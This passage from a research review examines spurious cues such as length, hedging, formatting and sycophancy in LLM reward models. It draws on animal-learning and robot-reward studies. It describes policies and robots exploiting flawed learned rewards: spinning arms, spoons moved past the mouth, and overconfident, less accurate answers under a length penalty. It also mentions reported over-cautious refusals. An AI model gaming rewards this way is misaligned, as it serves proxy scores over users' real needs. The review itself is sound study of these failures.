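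Length is also not always the largest bias. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy more than padding did in three of the four newer models, though the two tests used partly different questions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, hedging lowered accuracy by 27.1 points on average, compared with 7.5 for padding.

### Does a longer answer deserve a higher score?

A longer answer is sometimes better because it has room for more information. Fein and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues, who explain length bias through an answer's desirability and information density rather than as a mere spurious correlation. Fein and colleagues therefore don't require a reward model to ignore length everywhere. They require only that, when two answers are equally correct, length alone doesn't make the model prefer a wrong answer to either of them.

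It is hard to lengthen an answer without adding anything else. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer but "change nothing else". In one of their examples, the original sentence is about exercise improving cardiovascular health, strengthening muscles and reducing stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, so someone who prefers it might be responding to those details rather than to its length.

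People usually preferred the shorter answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs, and the majority chose the longer answer in 33.7% of the pairs that produced a clear winner. The reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. If a feature is causal when it influences the judge, length was causal for these people, but in the opposite direction from the one the models had learned.

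However, the three judges often disagreed. The paper's agreement statistics imply that they were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 clear pairs. A two-to-one majority is weak evidence that a model is wrong about any single pair, but the overall preference for shorter answers is too strong to attribute to chance.

### Two ways for length to gain weight

A feature can gain weight by predicting the winner directly or by correlating with a feature that judges care about. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives both routes for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the linear scores the paper assumes, the mathematics is the same as for a linear reward model with Bradley-Terry training.

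Take two features, quality and length. Let $m_q$ and $m_\ell$ be the average amounts by which the winner exceeds the loser on each, and let *c* be the average product of the two differences, which is positive if better answers tend to be longer. With both features scaled so that the mean squared difference is 1, and as long as the score gaps stay small, training ends with the weights

$$w_q = \frac{2\,(m_q - c\,m_\ell)}{1 - c^2}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{2\,(m_\ell - c\,m_q)}{1 - c^2}$$

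The term $m_\ell$ is the direct route, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias. The term $c\,m_q$ is the route through correlation, which they call leakage. Suppose winners are better than losers by 0.2 on average:

| Situation | *c* | $m_\ell$ | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length predicts the winner, unrelated to quality | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Quality explains all of length's advantage | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
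| Quality explains part of length's advantage | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Winners and losers are equally long on average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

The leakage term has a minus sign, so a positive correlation between length and quality lowers the weight on length. Some of length's success is due to quality, and the formula attributes that part to quality.

Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on a spurious feature is generally not zero if either route is open. The second line of the table is an important exception. Judges who care only about quality produce exactly this balance if the relation between quality and length is linear, so a linear model that could measure quality perfectly would end up giving length zero weight. A positive weight on length must then have another cause, which could be that the judges like length, the model has trouble measuring quality, or training stops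 early.

Ease matters when the model has trouble estimating quality. Suppose the judges and the comparisons are those of the second line, but the model's estimate of each quality difference has a random error as large as a typical difference. The weight on quality falls to 0.17 and the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.11, because the model uses length as a substitute for the quality it cannot detect. A prediction based only on how judges choose would miss this effect, and so would one based only on how easy length is to estimate, because the effect depends on how hard quality is to estimate.

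Stopping training early has a similar effect. The first training step moves each weight in proportion to its average advantage, so the weight on length grows half as much as the weight on quality, even if it will end at zero. In this example, the weight on length peaks at about 0.08, when the weight on quality is about 0.25, and then declines. The salient light in the Rescorla-Wagner calculation also gained strength before losing it.

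The last line of the table may explain why the newer models score long solutions lower. Suppose developers select comparisons so that winners are no longer than losers on average, while better answers still tend to be longer. Then, among answers of equal quality, the shorter one must win more often, and the model learns to penalise length. Nobody has shown that this happened to the models in Fein's test, but *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the related point that a model can still learn a style bias through correlation after the average difference in style is cancelled.

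### Why more of the same data does not help

The formula contains only averages over the data, so ten times as many comparisons from the same source would estimate those averages more precisely but would not change the weights. Moya and colleagues split a deployed model's error into a part that shrinks as the data grow and a part that comes from a change in the spurious feature's role between training and use. The second part does not depend on the size of the dataset.

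This doesn't contradict Marty's finding that more data can make a network abandon a shortcut, because Moya's calculation doesn't penalize complex features and describes the weights that remain once the model fits the data as well as it can.

Developers can calculate how well length or another surface feature predicts the label before they train anything. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, do this for a recipe that needs no judge. A larger and a smaller language model both answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as the winner. If the larger model shows a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a rule that looks only at that feature picks the winner with accuracy

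$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model writes a long answer 70% of the time and the smaller one 40%, length alone identifies the winner 65% of the time. Adding more prompts will not change that, because the difference in length comes from the models themselves.

Averaging over all prompts can hide how well length predicts the winner. Suppose half the prompts are chat and half are maths. In chat, the larger model writes long answers 80% of the time and the smaller one 40%. In maths, the larger model does so 30% of the time and the smaller one 70%. Both models then write long answers 55% of the time overall, so length appears not to predict the winner. But within each half, length predicts the winner correctly 70% of the time, and a model that recognises maths can learn to reward length in chat and penalise it in maths. A developer who wants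 to predict length bias should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each kind of prompt.

Drawing answers from many models weakens such accidental patterns, but length will still be predictive if stronger models tend to write longer answers. Curci and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Nuisance features in a controlled setting

With real preference data, nobody knows exactly what the judges wanted. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using simulated robot tasks, each with a predefined reward function. The researchers used that function to compare pairs of robot movements, trained a small network to learn a reward from the comparisons, and then trained a robot on the learned reward. They ran three tasks with 52,326 comparisons each.

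| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were highly accurate on comparisons like those in training, but the robots did badly. Each learned reward scored the failed behaviour higher than the successful one, so poor training of the robots was not the cause.

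In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, not on how fast the joints turn. But in the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved performance drastically, and the robot did worse the more of them remained.

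Ranking features by correlation beforehand would have put joint speed low, because its correlation was slight. It did so much damage because the robot could spin far faster than anything in the training data, so a small weight was multiplied by a very large value. Length may be dangerous for the same reason, since a language model in training can keep making its answers longer, whereas a list is either present or absent. Ranking features by their weight, or by their effect on ordinary answers, would not capture this.

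The feeding task is a closer match for length because the misleading feature was relevant to the task. The spoon's distance from the mouth matters, but in training the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position instead of a smaller distance, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from answers that were mostly too short would make the same kind of mistake, by extending a real relationship beyond the point where it holds.

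When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network in the feeding task, the robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The network put too much weight on the relevant features it still received, and it also used irrelevant ones such as a joint angle. Similarly, in the calculation above, length gained weight when quality was hard to read.

In the scratching task, the network had enough information to tell whether the robot had scratched the itch, but would have had to combine several inputs. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, which made the right feature easier to use without changing what the judge wanted. This is good evidence that availability affects what a learned evaluator rewards, though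 the network had only two hidden layers and its inputs were measurements instead of text.

### Five features compared

Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to testing length against other candidates. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature they rewrote 100 answers to have more of it, then rewrote them again to remove it, and compared the two versions. The table averages results from four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, Skywork.

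| Feature | How often it won in training, when only one answer had it | Models chose it | People chose it | Models disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | – | about 61% | much less often | above 50% |
| Length | – | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Sycophancy | – | slightly less than people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |

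The limit for length follows from the other rows and the paper's overall average of 39.4%. For the three features without a training figure, Bharadwaj and colleagues say the correlation with people's choices is largely the same in the training data as on the rewritten answers.

Whether the training data rank the features correctly depends on the outcome being predicted. Structure won more often than jargon in training, and the models chose structure far more often than jargon, so the data correctly predicted which of the two the models would choose more often. But people liked structure just as much as the models did. If the outcome is how much the models overvalue a feature compared with people, structure drops from first to fourth, with a gap of about zero. Only sycophancy ranks lower, because the models chose it slightly less often than people did. The gap is 26.6 points for jargon and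 26.4 for length. Vagueness probably has the largest gap, because the average across the five features is 20.5 points, which leaves about 50 points for vagueness and sycophancy together, and sycophancy's gap was small.

The models' preference for longer answers is hard to explain from the data alone. People chose the longer of the rewritten answers only a third of the time. If the training data had a similar correlation, a developer who checked it would have expected the models to avoid length. The two-feature formula allows a weight to have the opposite sign from the raw advantage, so the data might still explain the preference, but only through correlations with features that nobody reported.

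The training figures are also limited to pairs in which one answer had the feature, so they don't measure how useful the feature is across all pairs. If a fifth of all pairs differ in structure, a rule that follows structure in those pairs and guesses in the rest is right 53.1% of the time. Two answers almost always differ in length, so length would be the more useful guide overall even if a rule that followed it were right only 55% of the time when lengths differed.

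The disagreement column is a poor measure of reliance too. If the models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, regardless of which pairs people preferred it in, they would disagree with people about 49% of the time. The actual rate was just above 50%, which suggests that their choices had little to do with people's. For length, the same calculation gives 53%, and the actual rate was below 44%. So the models chose longer answers more often than people did, but they partly agreed with people about which longer answers were better.

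Structure and length are probably easy to detect, because they show in list markers and word count, while vagueness is probably hard, because it depends on what the answer says. Ease of detection would therefore predict stronger preferences for structure and length than for vagueness. This is right about structure, but the models chose vague answers as often as long ones. The vague answers may also have had an easily detected feature. In the paper's example, the vague answer is a series of short labelled points, so the models might have been rewarding its layout.

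With only five features, we can detect a badly wrong ranking but can hardly confirm a correct one. Of the 120 possible orders, only five match a given ranking exactly or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. A prediction would have to be that close for the probability of doing so well by chance to be below 5%. The comparison is also uneven. The questions used to test vagueness were about language processing research, those used to test sycophancy contained opinions, and the other three features shared a set of general questions. For vagueness, the human judges were three of the paper's authors.

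Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, asking them which answer was better. The language models chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, whereas the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. This difference suggests that no single ranking of these five features, by ease or anything else, would hold for both kinds of evaluator.

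### How easy is length to extract?

None of these studies measured how easily the language model could extract length before it was trained as a reward model. Lovering's description lengths are the closest measurement, but they concern older models and grammar, and even there sentence length was not always easy to extract.

Fein and colleagues took a related measurement on trained reward models. They trained a simple classifier to tell long solutions from short ones using each model's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the classifier scored at least 0.996 for the four newer models and 0.837 for DeBERTa. Length is therefore very easy to read from a trained reward model, at least when one solution is nearly three times as long as the other.

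How easily length can be read from a model does not predict the size of its length bias. DeBERTa had the lowest score but showed the largest effect of length, while the other four models had almost identical scores and penalties ranging from 7.5 to 25.0 points. In Skywork-Llama-8B, hedging was harder to read than length (0.869 compared with 0.999) but had a larger effect. None of these figures would count as an advance prediction, because preference training may have made length easier or harder to read.

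The same five models allow a rough comparison between the effects of the data and the starting model. The three Skywork models were trained the same way from different starting models, and their length penalties were 7.5, 11.8 and 13.9 points. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B both started from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 but were trained differently, and their penalties were 25.0 and 7.5 points. In this small sample, the training made more difference than the starting model, although the two developers' procedures differed in more than their data.

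A direct test would use the Skywork comparisons to measure the description length of each of Bharadwaj's five features in the starting models, and then check whether description length predicts the finished models' preferences better than the training correlations do. The test should also include a measure of quality, such as correctness in maths, because the weight a model gives to length depends partly on how hard quality is to learn.

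## What takes over when the favoured cue is removed?

When a learner can no longer use its favoured cue, another cue often takes over, but researchers have rarely predicted which one. Rats sometimes start responding to an overshadowed cue without further training on it. Suppressing one shortcut in an image classifier can increase the errors caused by another. In one experiment, a penalty on long answers made a language model more confident and less accurate.

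Removing the favoured cue further tests any theory that ranks cues, because the theory should also predict which cue the learner will use next. For length, this is a fairer test than predicting the favoured cue, since we already know that reward models can favour length but not which cue would replace it.

The effect of removing a cue depends on which system learns afterwards. A rat learns that its favoured cue no longer signals the outcome, and a developer can retrain a classifier on data in which a shortcut no longer works. In both cases, the system that relied on the cue changes. A developer can instead edit the scores of a finished reward model and train a *policy* (the model that writes the answers) on the edited scores. The reward model then learns nothing new, and any new behaviour comes from the policy.

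### Recovery from overshadowing

Suppose rats have learned to fear a light and a tone that came on together before a shock, and the light has overshadowed the tone. The experimenter repeatedly presents the light alone, without shock, until the rats stop fearing it, a procedure called extinction. The experimenter then tests the tone, which the rats have not heard since the original training.

The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no recovery. In the earlier example, the light ended training with a strength of 0.8 and the tone with 0.2. Extinction lowers the light's strength towards zero, but the model doesn't update the strength of an absent cue, so the tone stays at 0.2. If the shock later followed the tone alone, the error would be 0.8 and the tone would gain strength, but that would be new learning.

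Kaufman and Bolles (1981) and Matzel, Schachtman and Miller (1985) nevertheless found that rats responded more to the weaker cue after the stronger one was extinguished. Matzel, Shuster and Miller (1987), in *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound*, note that the 1985 recovery was only moderate. Extinguishing a different cue for the same shock did not produce this recovery.

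The 1987 study found that responding to the light recovered almost completely. Rats received eight trials in which a ten-second tone ended with a shock, and a light flashed during the tone's last five seconds. One group then had 48 extinction trials, in which the tone played alone. When the light came on at the test, these rats hesitated to drink about as much as rats trained with the light alone, and more than rats that had no extinction trials. But the two cues were about equally salient, and the tone probably overshadowed the light because it started earlier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a ranking by salience.

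*Cue competition as a retrieval deficit* (Denniston, Savastano and colleagues, 2003) did use cues of unequal salience. Rats learned that two pairs of cues each signalled a shock, with one cue in each pair more salient than the other. After 216 presentations of the salient cue from one pair without shock, the rats showed more fear of the less salient cue in that pair. Extinguishing the salient cue from the other pair did not have this effect. Which cue takes over may therefore depend on which cues the animal encountered together, and a single ranking of cues does not capture this.

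### Did the rats learn about the weaker cue all along?

The *comparator hypothesis*, which Ralph Miller and colleagues developed in the 1980s, holds that the rats did learn about the tone. On this view, cues compete at the test rather than during learning. When the rat hears the tone, it compares two expectations of the shock. One comes directly from the tone. The other is indirect, because the tone reminds the rat of the light, which reminds it of the shock. The strength of the indirect expectation is the product of the strengths of those two links, and the stronger it is, the less the rat responds to the tone.

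Suppose the tone's link to the shock is 0.6, the tone's link to the light is 0.8 and the light's link to the shock is 0.9. The indirect expectation of shock, through the light, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This exceeds the direct expectation of 0.6, so the rat shows little fear of the tone. If extinction cuts the light's link to the shock to 0.1, the indirect expectation falls to 0.08. The direct expectation is still 0.6, so the rat now shows fear of the tone.

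Newer learning rules also predict recovery, so recovery alone does not prove this account. In 1994, Van Hamme and Wasserman changed the 1972 formula by giving an absent cue a negative salience if the animal associates it with a cue that is present. With a salience of −0.05 for the absent tone and β = 0.5, the first light-alone trial has an error of −0.8, so the tone gains 0.02. Gershman's Kalman filter, which accounts for backward blocking, should produce a similar result.

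Denniston and colleagues tried to distinguish between the accounts. They trained rats on a new cue together with an overshadowed one, and the overshadowed cue did not block the new one. When they extinguished the overshadowing cue, the rats responded less to the new cue, as if the overshadowed cue had blocked it. The comparator hypothesis had predicted this, provided that the comparison affects what a cue brings to mind as well as the final response.

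However, one of the hypothesis's simpler predictions failed. If responses depend on the relative strength of the two cues, pairing the overshadowed cue with extra shocks should weaken the response to the overshadowing cue. Matzel and colleagues found no such weakening.

Other experimenters have found no recovery. In all seven of Holland's (1999) experiments, extinguishing the competing cue failed to reduce overshadowing or blocking, and it lowered the response to the weaker cue. Denniston and colleagues suggest that Holland's rats had responded to the weaker cue partly because it resembled the compound, so extinguishing the competing cue also weakened that response. Their own experiments did not control for this effect either, although it would have made recovery harder to find.

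Rauhut, McPhee and Ayres (1999) also found no recovery when the overshadowing cue was a noise and a fan being switched off. Denniston and colleagues report that Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues (1992) found none in taste-aversion experiments. *Spatial Overshadowing in Pigeons* (Wong, Leising and Blaisdell, 2016) reports evidence that pigeons using landmarks had failed to learn about the overshadowed landmark in the first place. Recovery probably does occur in some procedures, but nobody has established which details produce it.

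### Suppressing one of several shortcuts in images

Li and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in image classifiers and called it a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. Their UrbanCars pictures contain two shortcuts for identifying the type of car, the background and another object in the scene. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), reducing reliance on a labelled shortcut increased reliance on the unlabelled one. The accuracy gap due to the unlabelled shortcut was larger than under ordinary training, although the gap shrank for pictures with neither shortcut.

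*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how such a gap can widen even if the classifier puts no more weight on the second shortcut. In its linear model, each feature adds or subtracts the log-odds that it is right. Suppose that in training the car itself indicates the correct label 80% of the time, the background 95% and the object 90%. The table gives the results for a picture in which only the object is misleading, before and after the developer retrains the classifier on pictures with random backgrounds.

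| Evidence for the correct label | Ordinary training | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Background | 2.94 | 0 |
| Object | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Total | 2.13 (right) | −0.81 (wrong) |

The background had been offsetting the misleading object. Once the classifier stops using the background, it makes a new mistake, although the object's weight is unchanged. Whether its reliance on the object has increased depends on which output the researcher measures. Swapping the object changes the total by 4.4 both before and after the retraining, but the swap can reverse the classification only after the retraining.

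The retraining still helps on the hardest pictures, where both shortcuts mislead. Their total rises from about −3.8 to −0.81, so the classifier still gets them wrong, but by less. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group of pictures never falls as developers neutralise more shortcuts, as long as the edits leave the car intact.

The theory also predicts which shortcut takes over when one is neutralised, since the order of the others never changes. When features are imperfect predictors, as here, the next is the remaining shortcut with the highest log-odds, which anyone can calculate from counts before training. When the remaining features all predict the label perfectly, the next is the one with the largest squared size, which plays the role of salience in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

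In simulations with three or five shortcuts, Alavi repeatedly randomised each shortcut, measured how much the model's output changed, and neutralised the one with the largest effect. This recovered the predicted order in 94–98% of cases. The predictions about which groups would get worse mostly held when the researcher edited every training example, but only 35% of the predicted declines occurred when the researcher left half unedited.

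Alavi's model assumes that features are independent among examples with the same label. If they are correlated, retraining without the favoured cue can increase the weight on the cue that replaces it. For example, if winning answers exceed losing ones by 0.2 in both length and confidence, and the correlation term is 0.5, the two-feature formula for preference training gives each feature a weight of 0.27. A reward model retrained without access to length would give confidence a weight of 0.40.

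### A penalty on long answers

Lamparth and colleagues edited the score instead of retraining the reward model. Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they kept frozen. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the ones that scored better. Each answer's score was

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

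where λ here is the size of the penalty. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, so a 200-token answer lost 0, 8 or 16 points. They trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps, then tested them on other questions.

| Average result | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
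| Stated confidence, open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers. At the larger setting, it also raised the policy's stated confidence on open trivia questions while lowering its accuracy. Training without a penalty barely changed either, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias redirects the policy towards another feature associated with that bias.

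The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy earned reward by sounding confident, so the experiment shows a harmful side effect more clearly than its cause.

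### Why a fixed dataset cannot reveal the switch

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. This can show that length now affects the reward less, but a policy in training writes its own answers, and the effect of a length penalty depends on which other features correlate with length in those answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple example. The learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, while the true reward is quality alone. In the starting policy's answers, the three features follow bell curves with a variance of 1. Removing length from the learned reward then changes the average of any other feature *j* by

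$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\operatorname{cov}(j, \text{length})}{\beta}$$

where the covariance comes from the starting policy's answers and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. With β = 1, four starting policies give four different results:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
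| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed test data are the same in all four rows, so every test score is the same too, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the dataset.

The formula does not include the reward for confidence, so in this example confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model gave it no weight, because confident answers are shorter. The idea that pressure moves from one bias to another can therefore be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues also count any change in a second bias as substitution, and confidence falls in the harmful case they use for their proof.

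The proof requires test answers that differ from the starting policy's own. If the test set consists of that policy's answers and β is known, a developer can reweight them to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

Lamparth and colleagues found a related failure in a published length correction. The correction cut the average correlation between length and score across all prompts in a standard test set from 0.316 to 0.037 in five reward models. But a policy gains by writing a better answer to the same prompt, and among such answers the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

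### Was the successor named in advance?

The rat experiments and UrbanCars could not properly test which cue takes over, because each removal left only one obvious candidate. They could only test whether that cue would take over. Alavi's simulations did test an order of takeover, but in data built to fit the theory.

Lamparth and colleagues had reasons to expect confidence to take over when length was penalised. Language models can write longer answers when they are uncertain, partly because they hedge, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. In Fein's earlier tests, hedging affected this same Skywork reward model more than padding did. Those tests used a finished reward model, though, and they do not explain why confidence stayed flat when the policy trained without a penalty.

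The same reasoning would have named sycophancy as well. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore be expected to increase sycophancy. Yet the share of correct answers that the trained policies abandoned when a user questioned them was 58%, 65% and 60% at the three penalty settings, with no significant change. (Giving way under questioning is not quite the same as endorsing bad behaviour, and the policy was not one of the eight models.)

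The cue that takes over may also differ between systems. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models with a different reward model. They reported over-cautious refusals, which are nearly the opposite of overconfidence, but did not compare these refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

The covariance formula suggests a better test. Before adding the penalty, a developer could sample answers from the policy, measure how each candidate feature varies with length among answers to the same prompt, and write down which feature should change most. Lamparth and colleagues did not report this covariance for confidence in Llama's own answers, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the predicted ranking would have been right.

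## Can shortcuts that nobody has listed be found in advance?

Some unlisted shortcuts can be found in advance. A language model can read through training data, suggest features that might predict the label, and write code to count them. But this search only finds features that appear in the data and that a short program can detect, and it doesn't show which of them a model will rely on. Researchers can find that out by examining a trained model, but by then it is too late for a prediction.

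A ranking by salience or extractability can include only the candidate shortcuts that someone has already named. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, could compare only the five features they had chosen.

### A cue that was on nobody's list

Clever Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to read, count and do arithmetic. Its owner, von Osten, had spent four years teaching it with wooden pins and a counting frame. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the 1904 tests that explained the horse's success.

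Pfungst tested Hans on the same kinds of question when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner didn't. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests if nobody present did. In another test, two people each whispered a number in the horse's ear and asked for the sum. Hans got 29 of 31 sums right when both people knew both numbers, and 3 of 31 when each knew only their own.

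Pfungst could make this comparison without guessing what the cue was. It showed that the answers came from the questioner, and further tests narrowed down how they reached Hans. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question that was only thought, but the horse did just as well when Pfungst did not even think it. Large blinders lowered his accuracy much more. Hans was right in 2 of 35 tests when he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 tests when he could.

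So the cue was visual. Pfungst watched von Osten and noticed that he bent slightly forward after each question and jerked his head up very slightly once Hans had tapped the right number. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. When he lowered his head a little, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

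A ranking by salience would not have helped, because people would have ranked only the cues they had noticed. Even people who watched Pfungst closely saw the movements only if they already knew about them. A written record of the questions and answers would not have contained the cue either.

Pfungst could test his horse only after it had been trained, but a developer could run a similar test before training a reward model. The developer could hide the prompts and train a small classifier to pick the preferred response from each pair. If the classifier did better than chance, some feature of the responses would predict the preference regardless of the prompt. That feature might only be clear writing, so the test would show where to look for a shortcut without identifying one.

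### Searching the training data

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the process of listing shortcuts. Its main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that might not matter to the task. For each pattern, it writes a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. A second language model checks the code, and the program merges patterns that are nearly the same. On MNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to 172.

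The program then tests whether each pattern predicts a label by calculating an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, 53% of pairs with a negation in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with about 28% of pairs without one. The odds are 1.13 and 0.39, so the ratio is about 2.9. A pattern must have a ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant, first in one part of the data and then in a held-out part. Finally, the program scores the remaining patterns on their odds ratio, how common they are and how often they indicate the right label, and keeps the top ten.

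The ten patterns for MNLI included the dataset's two best-known biases, which link shared words to entailment and negation to contradiction. This is weak evidence that the search can find unknown shortcuts, because GPT-4o may have read about both biases.

A dataset of toxic online comments provides a better test. It comes with a list of eight identity groups whose mention can mislead classifiers. The search found six of them without seeing the list, while the ten single words that best predicted toxicity were all insults and included none of the groups. The search also found three patterns that were not on the list. One was frequent use of "you", and another was insulting words such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The statistics can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate reason for the label.

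### Which of these features does a model use?

To test whether a trained model relies on a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. They count the model as relying on the pattern if its probability for the label associated with that pattern falls significantly, by more than three percentage points on average.

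They applied this check to BERT and RoBERTa after training both on MNLI. The table gives five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Share of the label's examples with it | Drop in BERT (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
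| Negation in second sentence | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | No | No |

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both had learned from the same data, so no statistic calculated from the data alone could have predicted the difference.

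The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one that neither model relied on, according to the test. But this pattern is rare, and the test had only 27 examples of it. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that the test counted as used, so there were probably too few examples to tell.

Across the ten patterns, the drop in BERT has a rank correlation of 0.72 with how common the pattern is and −0.30 with its odds ratio. This fits Lim's finding that networks learn a feature faster when more examples share it. But ten overlapping patterns are a small sample, and many of the rewrites removed several patterns at once.

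The check can also miss patterns that a model relies on. In two sets of film reviews, words such as "brilliant" strongly predicted the label, but removing any of the 13 patterns tested hardly changed BERT's answers. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the opinion that the classifier has to detect. However, each rewritten review still had to be as positive or negative as before, so BERT could have used the removed words in the original review and other opinion words in the rewritten one.

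### What the search found in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers divided into six subsets. They did not check any reward model. The last column of the table follows from the odds ratios they report.

| Subset | Feature of the answer | Outcome | With feature | Without feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
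| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | 72% |

The search found the two best-known biases of reward models, length and formatting, although nobody had asked for either by name. The general instructions to GPT-4o hinted at length, however, by giving text length as an example of a pattern.

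Ravuru and Srivastava say that the results for Ties recover the known link between length and reward, but the link is in the opposite direction, because longer answers tended to lose in both Focus and Ties. A reward model trained on such data would be more likely to learn to penalise length, as several newer models do in maths, than to reward it.

Some of the other features are probably not shortcuts. When a prompt asked for personal information, refusals were always preferred, as the benchmark's designers presumably intended. In Ties, answers that named Harry Potter houses did well, most likely because of a particular question.

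In the sixth subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates predicted the outcome. The subset may still contain shortcuts, because a line of code can count words or look for a phrase but can't recognise a topic or a tone.

A search of the preference data can also miss biases that come from elsewhere, such as the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same data from different starting models ended up with different value biases.

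### Asking a language model to find biases in a finished reward model

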